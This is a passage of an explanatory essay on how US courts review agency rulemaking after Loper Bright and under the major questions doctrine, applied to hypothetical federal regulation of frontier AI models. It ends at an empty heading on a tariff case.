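# Judicial limits on agency discretion and delegated AI regulation in the United States, with Korea and Japan compared

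## How a US agency gets its power and how courts check it

Federal agencies in the United States have only the regulatory power that Congress gives them by statute. Lawyers use the term delegation when a legislature gives an agency, a minister or a president the power to make binding rules or decisions. A delegation can be narrow, such as a power to adjust one fee for inflation each year. A broadly worded statute instead sets a general aim or standard, such as preventing unreasonable risk, and lets the agency decide what that requires. A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its statutory power can sue, and a federal court then decides how far that power extends.

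In recent years the Supreme Court has read grants of power to agencies more narrowly. This matters for artificial intelligence because the main proposals for governing the most capable models, usually called frontier models, depend on an agency. Congress has not passed a general statute on these models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September 2026 eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, one still a discussion draft. All three would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce. No court has ruled on a law of this kind, so much of the analysis of how courts would treat one is prediction from cases on other subjects, such as student loans, power plants and telephone subsidies.

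The executive branch works largely through promises from AI developers, and no frontier AI statute backs its measures. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the commitment as keeping the country on a self-regulatory path. A White House task force then gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration also has what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a de facto licensing system for new models, but it had not published the terms by mid-October.

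### Frontier models and the case for leaving the details to an agency

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure in a way that a statute can use, so drafters often rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. A rule with a compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of operations, commonly 10^26.

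The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a definition works. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the bill together in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text starts from a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The model becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 operations. Further training of an existing model, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, counts toward the total.

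The computing threshold is a proxy for danger, and it can miss dangerous models or cover unremarkable ones. Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model with some worrying skill in biology. A threshold of 10^26 covers that model. If better training methods then halve the computing required, the next developer reaches the same skill with 0.6 × 10^26 operations and falls outside the law. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because more firms can then afford to train unremarkable models that exceed the threshold.

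Congress could write the threshold into the statute and amend it when it becomes outdated. A bill from September 2025 stayed close to that approach. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The July text of the FRONTIER Act delegates more power. A Commerce official may raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it, and must review it at least every two years. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, mentions a still broader option, a law authorizing the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model" itself. That would be an express delegation, meaning statutory language that directs an agency to define a term, set a threshold or fill in details.

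Legislators delegate so much power partly because agencies can hire people who understand the technology. Bullock points out that AI is poorly understood even compared with other new technologies and is prone to developing unexpected capabilities. Judges have also struggled with technical subjects. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes a remark that Justice John Paul Stevens made while the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical air-pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." But Caputo adds that as an agency's work becomes more expert and complex, it becomes harder for courts, Congress and the public to follow, and therefore to control.

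The other reason to delegate is speed. An agency can act faster than Congress, which may take years to amend a law and has not yet brought a frontier AI bill to a vote, but it still moves slowly compared with AI models, whose capabilities can change within months. Caputo gives the example of the national air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took the Environmental Protection Agency three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. An AI agency would work under the same procedural law. Hashim and colleagues make a similar complaint about the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the three pending bills, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

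South Korea and Japan often legislate through framework acts, which set aims and establish institutions but leave much of the detail to later instruments. Many of these instruments are decrees, which are binding rules the executive makes under a statute. The term covers ministerial ordinances in both countries, presidential decrees in Korea, and cabinet orders in Japan.

### From statute to rule

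Suppose Congress passes an act directing the Secretary of Commerce to define "frontier model" and to issue rules that prevent unreasonable risk to public safety from frontier models. The Secretary decides on a rule that covers every model above 10^26 operations and requires the developer to pay for outside safety testing 60 days before release.

The Secretary cannot simply announce this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must by default go through notice-and-comment rulemaking before a rule binds anyone. Section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, citing its legal authority and giving either the substance of the proposed rule or the issues involved. Interested people may send in written data, views or arguments. The agency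 considers and answers these comments, then issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose (the 200 pages on fine particles were a statement of this kind). In most cases it must publish the rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The Secretary may change the rule in response to comments, but courts require the final version to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that companies have had a fair chance to object to it. Courts would almost certainly accept a change in the testing deadline from 60 days to 45. Replacing the test with a government license would probably require the Secretary to start again with a new notice.

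An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must state its reasons in the rule. An AI regulator that learned of a dangerous model a week before release would presumably invoke this exception, and a court would then examine whether the emergency was real. Section 553 also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which some AI rules might involve.

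### From rule to lawsuit

A developer with a model just above the threshold now sues. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the conditions the developer must meet before a court considers the rule itself. Unless another statute provides for review, the developer must challenge a final agency action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The Secretary's published rule qualifies, but the proposal did not, and a press release or a non-binding guidance document often would not. The developer must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that the rule caused and that a court can remedy. A company that must pay for testing can easily show such an injury, but a citizen who thinks the rule is too weak may struggle to, because a general interest in better government does not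 count.

Challengers now have more time to sue over a rule than they used to. The default limit is six years, and in *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a 2027 rule, unless Congress had set a different deadline in the AI statute.

The developer will probably also ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. Section 705 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code allows this where necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Because an AI model may be obsolete before an appeal ends, this early ruling could matter as much as the final one.

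### What the court asks

The central question is whether the statute allows the rule, because a court must set aside an action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. Until 2024, Chevron deference helped agencies considerably by requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told courts to use their own judgment to find the statute's single best reading.

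Bullock illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors of one horsepower or more were not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule under Chevron. Today a court would decide whether a three-horsepower motor is "small" under the best reading of the statute. The department could still try to persuade the judges, and they may give weight to its experience, but they would not have to accept its reading.

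In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that some statutes are best read as giving the agency a choice. A court then determines the outer limits of that choice and checks that the agency acted reasonably within them. In the invented case, this helps the Secretary with half of the rule. The act expressly tells the Secretary to define "frontier model", so the 10^26 threshold is likely to survive if it is a sensible number. But the act does not mention compulsory testing before release. The developer will argue that rules "preventing unreasonable risk" can require precautions but cannot keep a product off the market for 60 days, and the court will decide that question for itself.

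If the testing requirement looks large enough, the developer can also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance must point to clear congressional authorization. The Supreme Court has never set out an exact test for what counts as major, so both sides in an AI case have a lot of room to argue. It applied the doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where the Secretary of Education had relied on a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules to cancel about $430 billion of loans. An agency's power has to come from Congress, so if the Secretary of Commerce loses on statutory authority, whether on the best reading of the statute or for lack of clear authorization, explaining the rule better will not save it.

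If the statute does allow the rule, the court then reviews how the agency reached its decision. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges check whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its choice, but they may not substitute their own policy. They look for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made. They also hold the agency to the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply new ones in court.

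The public comments would be the most likely source of legal trouble for an AI rule. If several researchers had submitted evidence that models trained with half the computing were just as dangerous, and the Secretary had adopted the 10^26 threshold without addressing it, the developer would have a strong case. The Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) because the agency had probably failed to answer one significant comment adequately. But the Congressional Research Service notes that courts sometimes defer particularly strongly to an agency's scientific and technical predictions, and a forecast of what a future model could do looks like such a prediction. A court can also set aside a rule for a procedural error, such as leaving out the comment period. Losing over the record or the procedure is usually less serious for the agency, which can fix the problem and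 issue much the same rule again, though this takes time.

The last question is whether Congress could give the agency the power at all. Many cases never get this far, because under section 706 of the U.S. Code, courts decide legal questions only "to the extent necessary to decision", and they can strike down a rule that the statute does not authorize without turning to the Constitution. The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand over its legislative power. A delegation is valid if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning enough guidance to follow. So far, this test has been easy to meet. On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a scheme under which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications carriers, finding that Congress had sufficiently guided the agency (SCOTUSblog, *Federal Communications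 Commission v. Consumers’ Research*).

The invented act would probably meet it too, since "unreasonable risk to public safety" gives the Secretary an aim and a limit. A drafter who wanted more certainty could add factors for the Secretary to weigh, but a developer could also use each one to argue that the statute does not allow the rule. If the developer won on the constitutional point, the delegation itself would fail, and the Secretary would lose the power to issue any rule under it, not only the testing requirement.

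## Loper Bright and the end of Chevron deference

The lawsuits that ended Chevron deference began as a dispute over who pays for observers on fishing boats. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, which governs fishing in US waters, lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. In 2020 the Service approved a rule that aimed to put observers on half the trips of certain Atlantic herring boats. If the Service decided a trip needed an observer but did not provide one at government expense, the boat's owner had to hire one. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court cited the Service's estimate that an observer could cost up to $710 a day and cut an owner's annual returns by up to a fifth.

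Congress had required foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programs and boats under the North Pacific fishery council to pay for observers, and it capped the charge for the last two groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It had enacted nothing similar for Atlantic herring, so the owners argued that the Service had no power to charge them. One appeals court answered that businesses normally bear the cost of complying with a regulation. An AI regulator would face the same dispute if Congress let it require outside audits of models without specifying who pays.

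### Chevron's two steps

Two appeals courts ruled for the Service by applying *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). That case concerned permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install a dirtier boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted a stricter rule.

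The Supreme Court told judges to handle such disputes in two steps. They first used the ordinary methods of reading a statute to ask whether Congress had directly settled the question. If it had, the agency's view did not matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the second step required judges to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have chosen another. In *Chevron* itself, the Court found that Congress had not chosen between the plant and the single machine, and it upheld the rule.

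In the herring case, the result depended on whether a judge saw an ambiguity. Two judges on the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, thought the Act left some question about who pays, so they accepted the Service's reading as reasonable. Judge Justin Walker dissented because he thought Congress had answered the question by charging other fleets and not this one. Chevron did not specify how much doubt made a statute ambiguous.

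### The 2024 decision

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act requires courts to defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but it does not require deference on legal questions. The Court concluded that judges must answer those questions for themselves, even when a statute is ambiguous.

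Roberts rejected as a fiction the presumption used to justify Chevron, that Congress wants the responsible agency to fill the gaps it leaves in a statute. He reasoned that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting, and nobody can infer from an accident whom Congress would have trusted to resolve it. He also wrote of statutory interpretations that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Judges have to settle on one meaning of an ambiguous statute when a case involves no agency, and Roberts saw no reason for them to stop short of that when it does.

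He also objected that Chevron let agencies keep replacing one permissible reading of an ambiguous statute with another. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, a study of notice-and-comment rules, concluded that the Court had overstated this "whiplash".

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that some statutes have no best reading to find. For example, Congress once told two agencies to bring about a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon. Kagan thought an agency should decide how many sightseeing flights that allows, over which parts of the park and at what hours, since it can study the canyon and answers to an elected president. Roberts believed that a court using all its methods will always reach a best meaning. If Kagan is right that Congress sometimes made no choice, a judge who announces the best meaning in those cases is setting policy.

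Under Loper Bright, earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain binding. To overturn one, a challenger needs a special reason beyond the decision's reliance on Chevron. A regulator working under a new AI statute would have no such decisions to rely on.

The Court also did not decide whether the herring boat owners had to pay. It sent the cases back, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island again ruled for the Service, this time without deferring to it.

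### The weight of an agency's view

Under *Loper Bright*, courts may still seek guidance from an agency's interpretation of a statute, a practice often called Skidmore respect or Skidmore deference. It comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which the Court treated an agency's opinions as a body of experience that courts can draw on. The weight of an opinion depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. In *Loper Bright*, the Court added that an agency's interpretation may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

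An AI regulator could benefit from that last point, but it would have trouble with consistency, because courts give most weight to a reading that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has kept ever since. One of the main reasons to have an agency regulate AI is that it can revise its approach as models change. If the regulator reinterprets a term every two years, each new reading will persuade judges less.

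Skidmore has made little visible difference so far. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) studied 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. In 49 cases, judges looked for the best reading of the statute and did not find that Congress had left the agency a choice. Of these, agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which judges considered Skidmore factors (53%) and 19 of the 34 in which they did not (56%). In a few cases, judges used the factors against an agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice.

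### Statutes that leave the agency a choice

Agencies have much more room when the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave them discretion. The Supreme Court described three ways Congress can do this. It can tell an agency to define a term. Nuclear companies, for instance, must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. It can also create a program and leave the agency to "fill up the details", a phrase the Court took from an 1825 case. Or it can limit the agency with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

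The court then decides only how far the grant extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could presumably choose how likely a radiation leak must be before a hazard counts as substantial, but it would have to explain its choice. It could not use the same power to make companies report weak finances, because no reading of "safety hazard" covers them.

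Judges limit an agency's discretion even when a statute uses a flexible word such as "appropriate". *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), one of the cases Roberts cited, concerned a statute that told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate certain power-plant emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that it did not have to consider cost in making that finding, although it expected compliance to cost $9.6 billion a year. The Court agreed that "appropriate" leaves an agency flexibility but held that the agency could not reasonably ignore cost altogether. A statute that let an AI regulator impose "appropriate" safeguards would probably also require the regulator to consider cost, even if it did not mention cost.

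A general power to issue rules gives the agency less protection. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* reports one panelist's view that such a power does not earn deference unless Congress also gave the agency some degree of discretion. Courts also disagree about which words grant discretion. Goodwin and Holm list "offense" and "crime of child abuse" among terms that judges could have read as granting it but did not. Kagan had predicted such disputes, recalling that Justice Antonin Scalia had supported Chevron partly because the older practice of examining each statute for a delegation produced so much uncertainty and litigation.

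Congress could go further and require deference in a particular law. Bullock suggested in 2024 that an AI statute might direct courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of named provisions. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so Congress can make exceptions by statute. But Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion that Chevron also violated the Constitution, so a developer would probably challenge such a clause. Congress could give the agency much the same freedom, with less legal risk, by instructing it to define a term.

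### Justice Kagan's AI statute

Kagan raised AI on 17 January 2024 at oral argument in *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the second of the two herring cases. WatersTechnology's *Chevron’s absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US* quotes her asking the fishermen's lawyer to suppose that Congress passes a sweeping AI bill with "all kinds of delegations". Congress would know that it could barely see a week ahead on AI and that it had left gaps, she said. She thought it would want people who understand AI to fill them. In her dissent, she listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters on which courts would now play a commanding role.

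In the majority opinion, Roberts answered the general concern about technical subjects without mentioning AI. He wrote that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutes and that courts did so before Chevron. Judges can draw on briefs from the parties and outside experts, and on the agency's own experience. If Congress dislikes the result, it can amend the statute.

This answer works well for part of Kagan's hypothetical, because courts would still have to respect any express delegations in her imagined bill under *Loper Bright*. The dispute is over gaps that Congress did not foresee. Suppose the bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer uses one model to write training text for another. Does the computing that produced the text count as training? Under Chevron, the regulator could have chosen either reasonable answer. Now a court would choose,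 perhaps years later, and its answer would bind the regulator even if developers had changed their methods again by then. If Congress had written "training, as the Secretary defines it", the regulator could have decided the matter and later revised its decision.

Roberts's remark that Congress can revise the statute is also less reassuring for AI than for fisheries. Congress has yet to pass a first frontier AI law, so a developer could rely on a mistaken reading for a long time before Congress corrected it.

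### Questions of law and questions of fact

The end of Chevron changed only how courts answer questions of law. The Administrative Procedure Act still requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy choices, so an agency gains a lot if the court treats a dispute as factual.

The two kinds of question often overlap. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), a labor board had decided that newsboys were "employees" of the newspapers they sold. The Supreme Court accepted the decision because it thought Congress had assigned that judgment mainly to the board. Roberts described such cases as limited to decisions closely bound up with facts, and noted that the Court had not followed them consistently. Kagan replied that an agency which decides whether newsboys are employees is also deciding what "employee" means. She wrote that she would be glad if the majority meant to keep deference for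 these mixed questions, because much of Chevron would survive, but she doubted that the majority meant this.

A statute might require extra safeguards for any AI model that can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If the regulator finds that a model has this ability, whether its test results support that finding is a question of fact. So are whether the testers worked hard enough to bring out everything the model can do, how much computing power its training used, whether safeguards will stop determined users, and what the next model will be able to do. Whether "biological weapon" includes a disease that kills only crops is a question of law. The meaning of "substantial help" falls between the two, and Congress could give the agency more discretion over it by adding words such as "as the Secretary determines".

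### How courts review technical findings

The main test for technical decisions comes from a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The Department of Transportation had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, but a new administration repealed the requirement before it took effect. The agency had learned that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in almost every car and that drivers could easily detach them, so it doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Court set the repeal aside because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags, which it should have considered even if the belts were useless.

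Under *State Farm*, an agency loses if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, overlooks an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert disagreement.

In the same month, the Court unanimously upheld a much more uncertain prediction in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would release nothing harmful into the environment, although no permanent storage site existed and the Commission acknowledged that it could not be sure. The justices wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

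Predictions about frontier models fit that description well. Suppose the regulator concludes from a trial with 40 volunteers that a model helps novices plan work with a dangerous virus, and the developer's expert thinks 40 is too few. A court would probably not intervene if the regulator had explained why it considered the trial large enough. But if a commenter had shown that volunteers with an ordinary search engine did just as well, and the regulator never responded, the developer could win under *State Farm* without persuading the judges that the model is safe.

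*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how demanding judges can be about such omissions. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed a plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states, with emissions limits based on which controls would be cost-effective. Commenters warned that states might drop out of the plan, and courts later blocked it in 12 states. Five justices suspended the plan because the agency had not explained why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states. In a dissent joined by three other justices, Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the limits probably did not depend on how many states took part, which would have made the missing explanation harmless. The first published version of the majority opinion confused the pollutants involved, nitrogen oxides, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The Court issued *Loper Bright* the next day.

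A year later, the Supreme Court supported deference to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal rail regulator had written an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it should have examined the extra drilling and refining the line would cause. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies. He distinguished this from *Loper Bright* because the agency was exercising discretion, not interpreting a statute.

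*Seven County* applied a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the decision may help an agency less when its rule imposes duties on a company. Together with *Ohio*, it suggests that courts are more likely to strike down an AI rule because the agency left an objection unanswered than because it relied on an uncertain forecast.

### The debit-card fee case

A dispute over debit card fees shows how courts' independent reading of a statute can affect an old rule. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve Board to limit the fees banks receive from merchants to amounts "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of a transaction. According to Courthouse News, the Board first suggested a cap of 12 cents but settled on 21 cents after intense lobbying. Merchants sued, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the rule under Chevron.

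Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and joined a new challenge in 2021. Lower courts dismissed the case as too late because the rule dated from 2011, but the Supreme Court revived it in 2024 with its ruling on the six-year limit. Corner Post could therefore challenge a rule issued before it opened, and do so in a part of the country where the D.C. Circuit's decision was not binding.

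It then won in August 2025, when a district judge cancelled the Board's entire regulation. Cooley's *District Court Vacates Regulation II’s Debit Card Interchange Fee Standard* (2025) explains that he suspended his order during the appeal to avoid leaving the market unregulated. On 26 October 2026, three Eighth Circuit judges unanimously agreed that the Board must rewrite the rule. KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) reports that Congress had limited the fees to the costs of processing transactions, while the Board had also counted labor, technology infrastructure and fraud prevention. The ruling is on hold while the Board can appeal. Pizzolato's *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (2026) reports that a second challenge was due before the Sixth Circuit in October.

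The Board lost because Congress had specified which costs counted, even though it had also used "reasonable", one of the flexible words in the *Loper Bright* list. An AI statute that listed the risks a regulator may consider would limit the regulator in the same way.

It is harder to judge how much the end of Chevron contributed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision, notes in *After Supreme Court Victory Opens Courthouse Doors, Corner Post Prevails on Remand* that the district judge no longer had to defer to the Board, and it thinks this mattered. The contrast with 2014 supports that view. But different judges heard the two cases, and judges who thought Congress had clearly excluded certain costs could have ruled against the Board even under Chevron, at its first step.

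### Deregulation and challenges to whole rules

The swipe-fee plaintiffs wanted stricter regulation of banks and won. Courts that interpret statutes independently can therefore rule against an agency for regulating too little. Chevron had often protected such agencies. In the 1984 case, the Court deferred to a rule that relaxed permit requirements, and the environmentalists who challenged it lost.

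The Trump administration has used *Loper Bright* to support deregulation. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 listed it among ten Supreme Court decisions that agencies should use to identify unlawful rules for repeal. That summer the Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing that the best reading of the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate them for climate reasons. Opponents can also use the decision, because the agency must now convince judges that its new reading is the right one, whereas under *Chevron* it would have needed only a reasonable one.

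The same would apply if a future administration tried to weaken an AI statute by reinterpreting it. Suppose Congress requires "independent" testing of frontier models, and the regulator later decides that a developer's own subsidiary is independent enough. A court would owe that reading no deference, but finding someone who could sue would be harder. A developer that must pay for tests has an obvious injury, as the truck stop did with its fees, but a member of the public who fears a dangerous model may not have standing. Developers would therefore probably benefit more from *Loper Bright* than people who want stricter rules.

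The timing of a lawsuit also affects who wins. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), gun owners and manufacturers challenged a federal rule on kits that people can assemble into untraceable firearms. They brought a facial challenge, meaning that they attacked the rule as a whole before the government had applied it to them. Seven justices upheld the rule, finding that at least some kits clearly counted as weapons under the Gun Control Act of 1968. An inexperienced person could turn one kit into a working gun in about 21 minutes. Such kits were enough to defeat the challenge, even if the rule might be unlawful for others that require more work.

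This test helps agencies considerably. If an AI regulator extended its rules to fine-tuned models, a developer that challenged the whole extension would lose as long as the statute covered some fine-tuned models. The developer would have to bring a separate challenge about its own model. But the Court adopted the test largely because of how the parties had argued, and Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent to using it in this kind of case, so later courts may limit it.

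### How often agencies win

Goodwin and Holm examined 91 cases, which give an early indication of the results. They counted a case as an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's interpretation, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under Chevron controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
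| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Several studies had found that agencies won more than 70 percent of the time under Chevron. One of them, by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, covered appeals-court decisions from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77 percent of the time when the court applied Chevron, 56 percent when it applied Skidmore and 39 percent when it gave no deference. So agencies now win less often than they did under Chevron, about as often as they did under Skidmore, and much more often than they did with no deference.

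These comparisons are rough because Goodwin and Holm do not explain how they found their cases, and with only 91 of them, chance alone could move the overall figure by about ten points in either direction. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted more than 400 citations of the decision in its first six months, so the 91 are a small selection. The 89 percent figure does not prove that adding the word "appropriate" to a statute would raise an agency's chances to that level, because a judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion is usually already close to upholding the rule.

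The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favors less regulation, argues in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the drop is evidence that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their powers. Government lawyers doubt that much has changed. A Justice Department official quoted by Thomson Reuters called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent", and Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports a similar assessment of the appeals courts. Because their job is to defend agencies, these lawyers have a reason to play down the decision.

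*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) provides better evidence that deference rules matter little. Stiglitz used language models, trained on cases that legal experts had labeled by hand, to analyze about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the courts adopted more deferential rules, and the arrival of Chevron in 1984 made no substantial difference. Stiglitz's explanation is that judges have too little time to examine most cases from scratch, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the rule is, and that they can usually find a way around the rule when they care about a case.

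His data do not cover the period after *Loper Bright*, and he acknowledges that agencies adjust to the courts, which is a problem for any count of wins. If deference encourages agencies to adopt bolder readings, they may lose as often as before while regulating much more. The reverse could happen now. Bullock expected the end of Chevron to discourage agencies from adopting controversial readings, and court records do not include rules that agencies never issue.

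That effect could be larger for AI than for most subjects. Bullock notes that courts used to defer most strongly on highly technical questions in fast-changing fields, so an AI regulator has lost more deference than an agency in a settled field. It would also be interpreting a new statute, with no earlier decisions to protect its readings. Careful drafting therefore matters much more than it did before 2024 for routine disputes about definitions and coverage.

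The end of Chevron probably matters less for the most ambitious AI rules. The Supreme Court had already refused to apply Chevron to questions of deep economic and political significance, and it had not deferred to any agency under Chevron since 2016. A rule that kept frontier models off the market until they passed a government test would have had a hard time getting deference even under the old law.

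## From West Virginia v. EPA to the 2026 tariff decision

One of the early cases that shaped the major questions doctrine concerned tobacco. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Its statute defined drugs broadly enough to cover any non-food product meant to change how the body works, and nicotine fits that definition. But in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), five justices ruled against the agency. The agency had told Congress for decades that it had no such power, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding. The justices doubted that Congress would have put so large an industry under the agency so indirectly. Congress gave the agency express power over tobacco in 2009.

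During the pandemic, the Court blocked two emergency measures for similar reasons. In *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021), a public health agency had banned evictions across much of the country. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the workplace safety regulator had ordered vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers. A majority first used the name "major questions doctrine" later in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a case about coal-fired power plants.

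### Power plants and student loans

Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit pollution from existing power plants. The limits must reflect the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA had usually based them on equipment or practices that a plant could adopt on its own site. Its 2015 Clean Power Plan relied partly on moving electricity production from dirtier plants to cleaner ones, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Major Questions Doctrine* (2022) calls generation shifting. The owner of a coal plant could comply by running it less, investing in gas, wind or solar power, or buying emission allowances. No existing coal plant could have met the limits just by running more cleanly. EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

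The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and the Trump administration later repealed it and issued a weaker rule. An appeals court threw out the repeal and the weaker rule in 2021. On 30 June 2022, in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that section 111(d) did not allow EPA to base limits on generation shifting.

Chief Justice Roberts accepted that generation shifting could be called a "system", but thought almost anything could. He wrote that in extraordinary cases an agency needs more than "a merely plausible textual basis" and must point to "clear congressional authorization". This case was extraordinary partly because EPA had used section 111(d) only a handful of times since 1970, and never to move production away from coal. According to a summary of the opinion by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), EPA also had no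 special expertise in the policy judgments involved, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such a program.

Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought Congress had chosen a broad word because it could not foresee which methods would work best, and she pointed out that limiting power plant pollution was EPA's normal job. The power industry had also met the plan's national target without being forced to, so she doubted the plan would have transformed anything. Her point about EPA's job matters for AI because EPA lost over its choice of method even though it was regulating a familiar kind of pollution from a familiar industry, under a provision about that pollution.

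A year later, the Court applied the doctrine to student loans in *Biden v. Nebraska*. The majority had already found that the statute did not allow the debt cancellation on an ordinary reading, as Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* explains, so the doctrine was a second reason for the same result. Kagan objected that the doctrine keeps Congress from making policy in the way it thinks best.

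### The tariff case

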